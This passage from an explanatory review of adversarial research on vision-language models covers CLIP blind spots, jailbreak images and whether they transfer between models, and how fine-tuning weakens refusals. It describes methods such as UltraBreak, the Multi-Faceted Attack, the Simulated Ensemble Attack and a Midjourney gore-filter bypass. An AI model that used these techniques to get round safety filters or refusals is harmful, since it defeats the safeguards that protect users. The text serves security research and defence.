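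A follow-up test by Tong and colleagues supports this doubt. They gave 27 inputs from their published examples to two generators that use other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses Google's T5, failed on 70.8 per cent of them, and DALL-E 3, which uses a private OpenAI encoder, failed on 69.3 per cent. These failures cannot all be inherited from CLIP's weights. Tong and colleagues suggest that the data used to train such encoders may share blind spots, which would lead separately trained encoders to fail in similar ways.

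Running MultiMon on T5 gave better evidence that systems inherit their encoder's errors. It found failures that CLIP doesn't have, such as confusion over what a pronoun refers to. In the paper's examples, sentences that trigger these failures misled DeepFloyd, which uses T5, but not Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP. The paper shows only a few such examples.

These blind spots can also weaken a product's safeguards. Midjourney had a filter that blocked requests for gory pictures. In under ten minutes, Tong and colleagues used the generator's poor handling of negation and time to write many sentences that were harmless as written but produced gore. This didn't require the filter and the generator to share a flaw, because the filter classified each sentence by its meaning and the generator didn't follow that meaning. Tong and colleagues reported the problem to Midjourney before publishing.

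Correcting CLIP would not correct the image generators already built on it. They were trained to produce images from the original vectors, so most would need retraining on the new ones.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to CLIP's vision encoder, which makes it closer to the supermarket's app. The researchers searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically although they clearly differ. Each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The researchers made 150 test items from these pairs, each with a simple question about both pictures, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

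A model scored on an item only if it answered correctly for both pictures. Since each question had two options, guessing gives 25 per cent. A model that gives both pictures the same answer scores nothing. The tests took place in late 2023, so the results are historical:

| Model | Items with both answers right |
|---|---|
| LLaVA (original) | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% |
| GPT-4V | 38.7% |

People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 did no better than guessing. The original LLaVA did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it often gave both pictures the same answer, as one would expect if its encoder represented them similarly.

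The researchers then had GPT-4 sort the differences into nine patterns, such as direction, number, viewpoint and text, and compared where CLIP failed with where the chatbots failed. The correlation across patterns was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which contain a CLIP-type encoder, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. There are two problems with concluding from this that the chatbots inherited CLIP's errors. First, Google's Bard and Gemini, which are not known to contain CLIP, scored 0.79 and 0.72, as high as InstructBLIP. Second, with only nine patterns the correlations are very uncertain, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for GPT-4V.

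Changing the encoder is a more direct test. When the researchers added DINOv2's vectors to CLIP's in the original LLaVA, the model's score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent, and it followed instructions as well as before. So the encoder caused at least part of the problem. In LLaVA-1.5 the same change raised the score only from 24.7 to 31.3 per cent, and with 150 test items that gain could be partly due to chance. Replacing CLIP entirely helped less and made the original LLaVA noticeably worse at following instructions.

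The remaining errors may come from the language model instead of the encoder. The similarity that defines a CLIP-blind pair compares one summary vector per picture, but LLaVA receives a vector for each square of the picture. Those vectors may still show which way the dog is facing even if the summaries don't, and the language model may fail to use them. The supermarket would need a different or retrained encoder if the current one has lost the small allergy symbol that distinguishes two packets. If the vectors still contain the symbol, fine-tuning the language model might be enough.

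### Models that train their own encoders

Most of these results concern CLIP or its close relatives. Mei and colleagues also attacked the encoders of two 2023 models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, whose developers had adapted the encoders to their own systems. The table gives captioning scores after each attack. The perturbation limit was 16/255, or 8/255 for the attacks from CLIP on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo.

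| Attack computed on | LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 79.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

Each attack severely degraded the models that contained the encoder it targeted and barely affected the others. Some scores rose slightly, probably because the test images differed. Qwen-VL's encoder is a large version of CLIP, so having a related encoder wasn't enough for the attack to transfer.

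Mei and colleagues suggest that large models develop specialised features that other models don't share. Their evidence is a plot in which vectors from three encoders form separate clusters. This is weak evidence, because separately trained encoders would not be expected to place their vectors in the same region even when they react to the same details.

The low transfer scores also depend on the attack. When Mei and colleagues computed the attack on a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations, mPLUG-Owl2's score fell to 88.0 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4. (A later section covers such robust encoders as a defence.) So a developer whose model withstands attacks computed on ordinary CLIP can't assume it will withstand attacks computed on other public encoders.

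Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, note that most earlier studies assumed that attacker and target had the same encoder or a similar one. When the encoders differ, an attack must disturb the target's encoder, and the disturbance must then reach something that the language model uses. They compared which fifth of a picture's squares mattered most to different models. Between LLaVA and CLIP's own ViT-L/14 encoder, the overlap (shared squares divided by all squares chosen by either) was 0.112, close to the 0.11 expected from two random choices. So knowing which squares stand out in the encoder may barely help an attacker predict which ones LLaVA relies on when it writes.

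The overlap with LLaVA doubled to 0.223 for squares that correspond to a caption of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrated their changes on those squares, and report that the resulting attack transfers better than earlier encoder attacks to both open and commercial models. Transfer in the older studies may have been poor partly because the attacks were weak.

It is still unclear whether CLIP's errors persist in models from 2025 and 2026. Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, started from SigLIP-2, whose predecessor, SigLIP, had many of CLIP's blind spots in milder form. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested how well encoders match pairs of pictures with descriptions. SigLIP got 37.8 per cent of pairs right, against 19.3 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP at the same image size, and no encoder tested passed 40 per cent. Qwen's further training could have corrected many of these blind spots, because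 training on questions about direction or number rewards a model for picking up details that captions leave out. Some may remain, though, and a model's overall test scores won't show whether they do.

However, systems built on a model with a newly trained encoder can still inherit that encoder's errors. Anyone who builds on Qwen3-VL inherits Qwen's encoder instead of OpenAI's, and its weights are just as public. Mei and colleagues found that attacks on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL failed against other models but reduced the captioning scores of the models containing those encoders to 7 and 14 per cent of their original values, respectively.

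## Do jailbreak images carry over from one model to another?

An attack on a vision encoder succeeds if it causes a wrong caption or answer. Jailbreaking a model with an image is harder, because the image must stop the model from refusing a harmful request while leaving it able to interpret the request and answer fluently. Mia and Amini made such images for BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with access to the models' weights. An attacker without that access needs images made on other models to work on the target.

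### A broad search that found almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak images carry over between more than 40 open models. Most belonged to Prismatic, a family of VLMs that combine different encoders, language models and training data but otherwise follow one design. The team added 18 versions of their own with newer language models. This let them check whether an image transferred better between models with the same encoder or the same language model.

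Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would work with any harmful request, and put no limit on how much the picture could change. Each attack started from random noise or an ordinary photograph and adjusted the pixels to make harmful answers more likely. Claude 3 Opus then rated the model's answers to new requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent therefore means that the average rating was in the middle of the scale, not that the model complied with half the requests.

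In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, every image worked on the model used to make it, and safety training of the language model didn't slow the attack. None of the images worked on any other model, even when the two models had the same encoder or the same language model. Changing the starting picture or the set of harmful requests made no difference.

Attackers often improve transfer by computing an attack on several models at once, hoping to find a weakness they all share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

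One possible explanation, suggested by that last result, is that the attack has so many pictures to choose from that it finds one that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models and nothing they have in common. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, has 256^786,432 possible versions, a number with about 1.9 million digits. A text attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has only about 10^104. If this explanation is right, restricting the picture should improve transfer.

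### Near-copies are the exception

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested for transfer between closely related models, where it should be easiest. They used four Prismatic models that started from the same CLIP encoder, language model and randomly initialised projector. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on the same data plus one or two other datasets. They also compared versions of a single model saved at different points in training.

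| Model that received the image | Score without attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 15–30% | about 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through its data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same starting point, projector trained separately first | not given | no transfer |

The second row shows partial transfer. The third comes from a series in which the image worked best on versions saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes, less well after two, and hardly at all after three. The training data stayed the same throughout, so further training alone made the attack almost completely ineffective.

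The last row is harder to explain. The two models started from identical parts, but the image didn't transfer at all. The attacked model's projector and language model were trained together from the start, whereas the resistant model followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model matters a lot. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single model trained in two stages.

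Attacking several near-copies at once worked much better than attacking several unrelated models. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine closely related models, made images on one, two or eight of them, and tested the images on a model they had left out. Transfer improved with each increase, and images made on eight models reached nearly the maximum score, except against the model trained in two stages, which again resisted them. An attacker who knows which open model an application started from could train such relatives. The Simulated Ensemble Attack, covered in the next section, uses a similar idea against fine-tuned models. But Schaeffer and colleagues had no measure of how similar models must be for images to transfer, so a developer can't look up whether a derived model is still at risk.

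The negative result on transfer does not protect an application that runs a published model unchanged. If the supermarket's app did so, an attacker could download the same weights and use them to make the jailbreak image, which would then not need to transfer to a different model.

### How scoring can create apparent transfer

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported jailbreak images that transferred between models, in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024). Schaeffer and colleagues examined why their own results differed, and several of their suggested explanations concern how results were counted.

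Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, so their figure is a non-refusal rate that includes nonsense answers. They gave no figures for the same models without the jailbreak image. Their result for LLaVA, about 25 per cent, is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. In one published example, LLaVA wrote a fake news article in response to a jailbreak image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request with no image, it wrote nearly the same article.

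Evidence that a jailbreak image transfers to another model has to include that model's result for the same request without the altered image. If the attack adds text, the evidence also has to include the result for that text alone.

### UltraBreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides both comparisons. Its attack, UltraBreak, also searches for one image that works for all harmful requests, but the image must keep working when it is shifted, rotated or resized, and the attack penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search targets answers with the right meaning instead of an exact wording. The resulting image has a visible pattern with letter-like shapes and does not look like an ordinary photograph. The attack also adds some text to the request.

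Cui and colleagues made the image using Qwen2-VL and had a language model judge whether each answer satisfied the harmful request. The table shows their results on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The average excludes Qwen2-VL because the attacker had its weights.

| Model | No attack | Added text, no image | Added text, unrestricted image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
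| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Average of the other four | 6.3% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 57.6% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the added text alone raised the attack success rate from 21.4 to 91.2 per cent, and the image made almost no difference. On Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, the text had almost no effect and the image produced nearly all of the rise. GLM comes from a different developer and model family, so this is the kind of transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

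The column for the unrestricted image shows a setup and result similar to those of their earlier experiment. The image worked well on the surrogate, but on the other models it added an average of only about four points to the result for the text alone. An older attack that Cui and colleagues ran for comparison transferred even less well. It reached 70.0 per cent on the surrogate but 5.2 per cent across five other models, slightly below the 6.0 per cent they recorded with no attack. The contrast supports the suggestion that unrestricted images fail to transfer because they are too loosely constrained. It also means that the transfer failures of 2024 were partly due to the attack, so developers shouldn't treat them as a lasting property of VLMs.

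UltraBreak is less effective than its success rates suggest if we also consider the quality of the answers. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. UltraBreak raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

Its results on commercial models are weaker evidence of transfer. The average attack success rate rose from 20.00 to 32.26 per cent across three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from this test, and the percentages suggest that it used only about 50 requests. If so, Claude's rise from 6 to 16 per cent is a difference of five answers. The published comparison without the image covers only open models, so the added text may explain some of the increase.

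FigStep, which writes each harmful request into its own picture, does nearly as well as UltraBreak without using a surrogate model. On a set of requests from the FigStep study, its success rate averaged 66.5 per cent across five open models, compared with 71.1 per cent for UltraBreak and 40.6 per cent with no attack. UltraBreak's advantage is that the same picture can be used for every request, so an attacker who can prepare a new picture each time gains little from it.

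### Multi-Faceted Attack

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, report higher figures against commercial products. The attack succeeded in 58.5 per cent of attempts across 17 models, as judged by a majority vote of five people. The paper gives 52.8 per cent for the nine commercial models, although its results for those models individually average 52.2 per cent.

The attack has three parts: the jailbreak image, a harmless-looking task that contains the harmful request, and text that misleads the filters screening a product's inputs and outputs. The headline figures therefore don't measure how well the image alone transfers. An older text-only attack beat the combined one on Grok-2-Vision and Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the image may not have been necessary on those products. An older jailbreak image alone averaged about 12 per cent on the nine commercial models.

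Yang and colleagues tested their image separately on six open models. They made it using MiniGPT-4's encoder, trying to give the image the same internal vector as malicious standing instructions. Across the six models, the success rate rose from 17.5 per cent without an attack to 59.6 per cent with the image. Excluding MiniGPT-4, which is one of the six, it still rose from 14.5 to 53.5 per cent. Even on NVLM-D-72B, a much bigger model, it rose from 5.0 to 47.5 per cent.

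These figures are the most direct challenge to the negative result, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the runs without an attack included an ordinary picture. If they were text only, part of the rise could come from having any picture in the prompt. The image also had little effect on Llama 3.2 Vision, raising the success rate from 10.0 to 17.5 per cent. On that model, the disguised request alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as the full attack.

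### Do the later results contradict the earlier one?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the image should do | Get a useful answer to any harmful request | The same | Override the developer's standing instructions |
| Restrictions on the image | None | Smooth, and effective after shifting and resizing | None stated in the main text |
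| Text added to the request | None | Yes | Yes, in two of the three parts |
| Models tested | Over 40 open | 6 open, 3 commercial | 8 open, 9 commercial |
| Judge of success | Claude 3 Opus, rating harm and usefulness | A language model | Five people |

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pursues a different goal. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) classes that paper's attack as targeted, meaning that the attacker aims for a chosen outcome rather than one image that overrides refusals in general. Finding such an image is more demanding, so targeted attacks can succeed even if attempts to find one fail.

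UltraBreak is evidence that a jailbreak image can transfer between unrelated models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their work didn't rule such attacks out, and their narrower finding still stands because unrestricted images also failed in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

### Why an attack on the input can transfer

The absence of transfer was surprising because text jailbreaks often work on models other than the ones used to make them. Gupta and colleagues found that text jailbreaks transfer even within the Prismatic family. They computed a string of text on two of its models and added it to harmful requests, with no image, for 14 others. The success rate varied widely between models and reached 100 per cent on some.

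They explain the difference by whether an attack changes the network's input or its representation, the vectors it computes internally. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still use different internal vectors, and this affects the two kinds of attack differently.

Consider a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and combines its entries, using fixed weights w, into one number:

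f(x) = w · φ(x)

Let this number measure how willing the network is to comply with a request. Now suppose a second network stores every vector in rotated form, and that its weights are rotated to match. If Q is a rotation, Q⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it, and Qᵀ its transpose (for a rotation, the same as Q⁻¹), the second network computes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same answer to everything.

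An attack on the input replaces x with x + δ. The equation holds for every input, including x + δ, so the attack transfers perfectly, raising both networks' tendency to comply by the same amount.

An attack on the representation leaves x alone and adds a vector δ to the network's internal vector. In the first network, this raises the output by w · δ. In the second, the same δ meets the rotated weights and raises the output by

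(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two effects are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, which means the two networks' representations must align in the direction the attack uses.

### The same argument with numbers

Suppose the internal vectors have two entries. The first network has weights w = (2, 0), and a request gives the vector φ(x) = (3, 1), so the output is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. The most effective attack of length 1 points in the same direction as the weights, so it is δ = (1, 0). It raises the output by 2, to 8.

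If Q rotates by 60 degrees, the second network's weights are about (1, −1.73) and its vector for the same request is about (2.37, −2.10). Its output is 1 × 2.37 + 1.73 × 2.10 = 6, the same as the first network's. But adding δ = (1, 0) raises the output by 1 × 1 + (−1.73) × 0 = 1, half as much as in the first network.

With a rotation of 90 degrees, the weights become (0, −2) and the attack has no effect. With 120 degrees it lowers the output by 1, so the model becomes more likely to refuse. For the most effective attack, the general rule is

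harm to the second network ÷ harm to the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version.

Language models use much longer vectors, such as LLaVA's with 4,096 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a random rotation almost always turns a vector nearly at right angles to its old direction. The harm is then as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. Ignoring the sign, Gupta and colleagues show that its average size for H dimensions is approximately

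√(2 ÷ (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2 per cent of the original harm. The chance that at least a tenth of the harm carries over is less than three in a billion, by another of their formulas.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a jailbreak image resembles an attack on a model's representations. Every model receives the same typed words, whereas a picture reaches the language model only as vectors from the projector. A jailbreak image made for one model produces vectors that push its language model towards complying, but another model's projector may turn the same image into vectors that point in a different direction.

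### How well the theory fits real models

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Pixel changes computed on one classifier fooled the others about as often as they fooled the original. Changes to the internal vectors mostly worked only on the original classifier, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks may still have been similar.

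Results were similar for language models. An attack on the vectors that enter a model hardly ever worked on an independently trained model, but it often worked at full strength among 13 versions of one Llama model. Gupta and colleagues had made these versions by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving it at several points. The versions' internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. This fits the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found between near-copies, and suggests that developers can't rely on light fine-tuning to make a model different enough to prevent transfer.

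The evidence suggests that transfer between VLMs breaks down at the projector. Gupta and colleagues found no pair of models whose vectors agreed closely just after the projector. When they computed an attack on those vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and the projector, it transferred. Someone who can only upload a photograph couldn't carry out this attack.

A weakness of the theory is that real models aren't random rotations of one another, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The 1.2 per cent figure describes two networks that compute the same function but whose representations aren't aligned at all. It doesn't predict the result for any actual pair, because near-copies are much better aligned and unrelated models also compute different functions.

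Whether a picture belongs on the representation side is also debatable, because for the whole VLM a picture is as much an input as text is. If two VLMs gave the same answer to every combination of picture and question, the theory's equation would guarantee that jailbreak images transferred between them. The mathematics therefore can't explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer unless different models also process pictures differently, which only experiments can show.

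Gupta and colleagues measured alignment with both cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA), but cosine similarity looks like the better guide to this kind of transfer. CKA measures whether the same inputs are similar to one another in both models. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves CKA unchanged, so the pair of networks for which the theory predicts failure would get a perfect score. Some of the independent language models had a CKA as high as 0.99 even though their vectors pointed in unrelated directions.

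The projector can't be the whole explanation either. Gupta and colleagues cite *Gradient-Based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), in which Rando and colleagues found poor transfer between Chameleon models. These models process pictures and text together from the start instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that they also represent pictures differently from one another, but didn't test any. Many of the largest current models also combine pictures and text early, so this gap in testing affects many applications.

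### Changing what a model sees and changing what it refuses

Any explanation also has to account for the image attacks that do transfer, such as those that Hu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues computed using only CLIP-type encoders. Those attacks often transferred to models with the same or a similar encoder, but Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images did not transfer even under that condition.

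These findings probably differ because disrupting features that models share is easier than steering a different language model towards a particular behaviour. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two aims on the same models under the same conditions. The example with two-entry vectors shows how it could work. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the attack (1, 0) no longer affects the willingness to comply, but it still moves the internal vector by its full length of 1. A jailbreak needs movement in one particular direction, whereas a large movement in almost any direction may spoil a caption, because a good caption depends on many directions at once.

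Some attacks also transfer a chosen meaning, so disruption alone can't explain why attacks carry over. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene of the attacker's choosing, such as a market. They made the pictures using three public CLIP encoders as surrogates, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 81.6 per cent on Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods using the same surrogates averaged 36.2 and 44.0 per cent.

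This makes it more likely that the important difference is between perception and refusal. Developers train their models to describe the same world, so if several CLIP encoders encode a picture as a market, a commercial model may well do so too. In the theory's terms, the models compute nearly the same function when they describe a scene, so an attack on the input should transfer. Refusals depend on each developer's language model and safety training, which vary much more. The same idea might explain why UltraBreak transfers, since most VLMs learn to read and its pattern has shapes like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest this, but they didn't test whether the models were reading the pattern.

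Developers of the commercial models haven't published which encoders they use, so this success doesn't show that the models inherited a flaw from CLIP. Separately trained encoders may have the same weakness.

An attack on a model's perception can cause a safety failure even if the model's refusals still work. Nie and colleagues report that their attack let unsafe images pass content moderation because the moderating model misidentified them as harmless. Longer reasoning before answering was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective.

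## Does fine-tuning remove a base model's weaknesses?

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model and changes during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images can transfer between such near-copies, so the supermarket can't assume that training an open model on its own photographs will protect the app from jailbreak images made on the published version. Fine-tuning could remove some weaknesses, leave others in place, and add new ones, all in the same model.

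Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B) and attacked the fine-tuned models in the grey-box setting, without querying them while preparing the attack.

The fine-tuning used two training sets. OmniAlign-V contains 205,000 general questions about images, with detailed answers of the kind people prefer. The Multi-Image Safety (MIS) set contains 3,927 examples that teach a model to work out why a request is dangerous before answering. The MIS runs also varied in which parts of the model the training could change.

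### General fine-tuning weakens refusals

With no attack, the original 7B model failed to refuse two of 520 harmful requests (0.38 per cent). Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned only its language model on OmniAlign-V. The non-refusal rate (NRR) on the same requests rose to 45.38 per cent (236 requests), so the fine-tuning introduced this failure.

The NRR doesn't show how many of those 236 answers were dangerous. Wang and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, so even a warning in unusual words counts as a non-refusal. Their attack success rate (ASR) is narrower. It counts an answer only if it contains the phrase of agreement that the attack aims for and no refusal keyword. The two measures gave very different pictures of the fine-tuned model:

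| Attack, made on the base 7B model | Base model: ASR | Base model: NRR | Fine-tuned: ASR | Fine-tuned: NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.38% | – | 45.38% |
| Ordinary jailbreak image, limit 16/255 | 84.68% | 96.79% | 3.53% | 91.03% |
| Ordinary jailbreak image, limit 64/255 | 97.18% | 99.87% | 35.38% | 90.26% |
| Ordinary jailbreak image, no limit | 98.78% | 99.04% | 13.72% | 75.77% |
| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 99.68% | 99.68% | 99.42% | 99.42% |

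In the second row, the ASR of 3.53 per cent doesn't count harmful answers that lack the expected phrase, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning almost removed the weakness. The fine-tuned model already answered almost half of the requests with no attack, so much of the 91.03 per cent NRR is not due to the image, and the figure doesn't show that the image's effect carried over nearly intact.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the non-refusals to the general loss of safety. That explains the first 45 percentage points but not the rise from 45% to 91%. The image evidently had some effect, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary photograph, which might have had an effect too. The stricter count that Ren and colleagues use would help here, because it doesn't make a model that has only become worse at following instructions look jailbroken.

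### Why harmless training data has this effect

VLMs typically rely on their language model's safety training, as LLaVA-1.5 did. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds that an internal direction associated with refusing, measured on text alone, also works when the input includes an image. If refusals depend mainly on the language model, fine-tuning that model on data that never calls for a refusal can easily weaken them.

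Studies of text-only models suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. According to *DataShield* (2026), the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but becomes more inclined to comply with requests in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which just 100 harmless examples severely reduced safety.

The format of the fine-tuning examples may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most. If the finding holds for VLMs, fine-tuning on a supermarket's catalogue could weaken safety more than its harmless content suggests, because the catalogue consists largely of lists.

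The language model may be only part of the explanation. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar loss in models that take sound as input, where it depended on the encoder's design.

### Harmful examples in a narrow dataset

A developer's data may also contain harmful material that nobody noticed. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) simulated this with Google's Gemma3-4B. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned the model on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it general questions, some about everyday photographs and some in text alone. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or biased they were, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

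The original model scored 1.37 on questions about photographs, where higher is worse. The fine-tuned model scored 70.71 on those questions and 41.19 on text-only ones. A version fine-tuned with far fewer trainable weights scored just 1.19 on text-only questions, although its answers about photographs had already become much worse. A developer who tested that version only with text would have found almost nothing wrong.

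These scores are not percentages of harmful answers, and the choice of photographs may have raised them. Everyday photographs often show people, and the published examples of bad answers are stereotypes, so the model may partly have been repeating what it learned about faces rather than developing new kinds of harmful behaviour. Still, the score also rose sharply when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

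### Updating the encoder defeats ordinary jailbreak images

Wang and colleagues' experiments with MIS show what fine-tuning can remove. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of two kinds of image made on the base model with no limit on pixel changes. The last two columns are for the researchers' own attack, the Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA).

| Parts that MIS training changed | Ordinary image, 2B | Ordinary image, 7B | SEA, 2B | SEA, 7B |
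|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.81% | 98.78% | 99.74% | 99.68% |
| Language model | 52.24% | 43.14% | 98.91% | 93.08% |
| Language model and projector | 46.67% | 46.34% | 99.17% | 92.63% |
| Language model and encoder | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.67% | 89.23% |
| All three | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.41% | 86.54% |

Ordinary adversarial images still worked in part when the encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, but stopped working when fine-tuning updated it. Limiting the pixel changes didn't alter this pattern. Across all the limits tested, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 23.72 and 70.83 per cent with a frozen encoder and zero with an updated one.

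Every row used the same safety examples, so those examples alone can't explain the zeros. Changing the encoder made the difference. This fits the 2018 study of image classifiers by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in which the attack became less effective as the developer retrained more layers.

Updating the projector made almost no difference. This is surprising because Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed completely on a model whose projector had been through a separate first stage of training. This may be because a fine-tuned projector starts from the base model's trained projector and stays close to it, while a separately trained one can end up quite different.

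MIS training also made a text-only attack less effective. The attack, which tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, succeeded on 90.38 per cent of requests to the original 2B model. After MIS training, it succeeded on 5.38 to 8.85 per cent, depending on which parts of the model were trained.

### Images that tolerate changed weights

The weakness remains despite the zeros. An ordinary jailbreak image fits one exact set of weights. SEA instead looks for an image that works on many slightly altered copies of the base model's encoder, which stand in for derived models the attacker can't see. It also adds the typed instruction just described. On models with full MIS training, where ordinary images never worked, SEA succeeded on 96.41 per cent of requests for the 2B model and 86.54 per cent for the 7B model.

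A weakness can persist in this way because fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour gradually. Let s(x, w) measure how strongly an image x pushes a model with weights w towards complying, with a positive value meaning that the jailbreak works. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, then approximately

s(x, w + Δ) ≈ s(x, w) + g · Δ

where g describes how sensitive the score is to each weight. The image survives fine-tuning if its original score is larger than whatever the change takes away.

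Suppose one image scores 3 on the base model but loses 10 points for each unit of change in the encoder, while a second scores 2 but loses only 1 point per unit. The first looks like the better attack on the base model. After fine-tuning changes the encoder by half a unit, the first image scores 3 − 5 = −2 and fails, while the second scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and still works. Searching over many altered copies of the encoder favours the second kind of image, because the first would fail on many of those copies.

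This explanation is incomplete because SEA changes the encoder at random, whereas fine-tuning changes it in whatever direction suits the training data. An image that works on thousands of randomly altered encoders could still fail on a fine-tuned one. That evidently didn't happen in these experiments, and Wang and colleagues point out that most fine-tuned VLMs keep their encoder's weights close to the originals. Much longer training, such as the 2.1 trillion tokens on which the Qwen team trained all of Qwen3-VL, could move an encoder's weights well outside the range covered by SEA's random changes.

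### How far to trust the result

The most serious doubt concerns the typed instruction. It tells the model to produce the same kind of phrase that the scoring then looks for. Wang and colleagues tested parts of the attack separately on the fully MIS-tuned 7B model:

| Attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| Typed instruction alone | 1.92% |
| Typed instruction and an image made without altered encoders | 1.92% |
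| Image made with altered encoders, no typed instruction | 17.69% |
| Full SEA | 86.54% |

The instruction has almost no effect alone, so it can't explain the 86.54 per cent figure by itself. But once the image has weakened the model's refusals, the instruction may change the wording of answers that would have complied anyway, so that the keyword test counts them. The gap between 17.69 and 86.54 per cent could therefore include both newly harmful answers and answers that would have been harmful anyway but now contain the right phrase. The keyword test can't separate the two, and it doesn't check whether an answer would help someone do harm.

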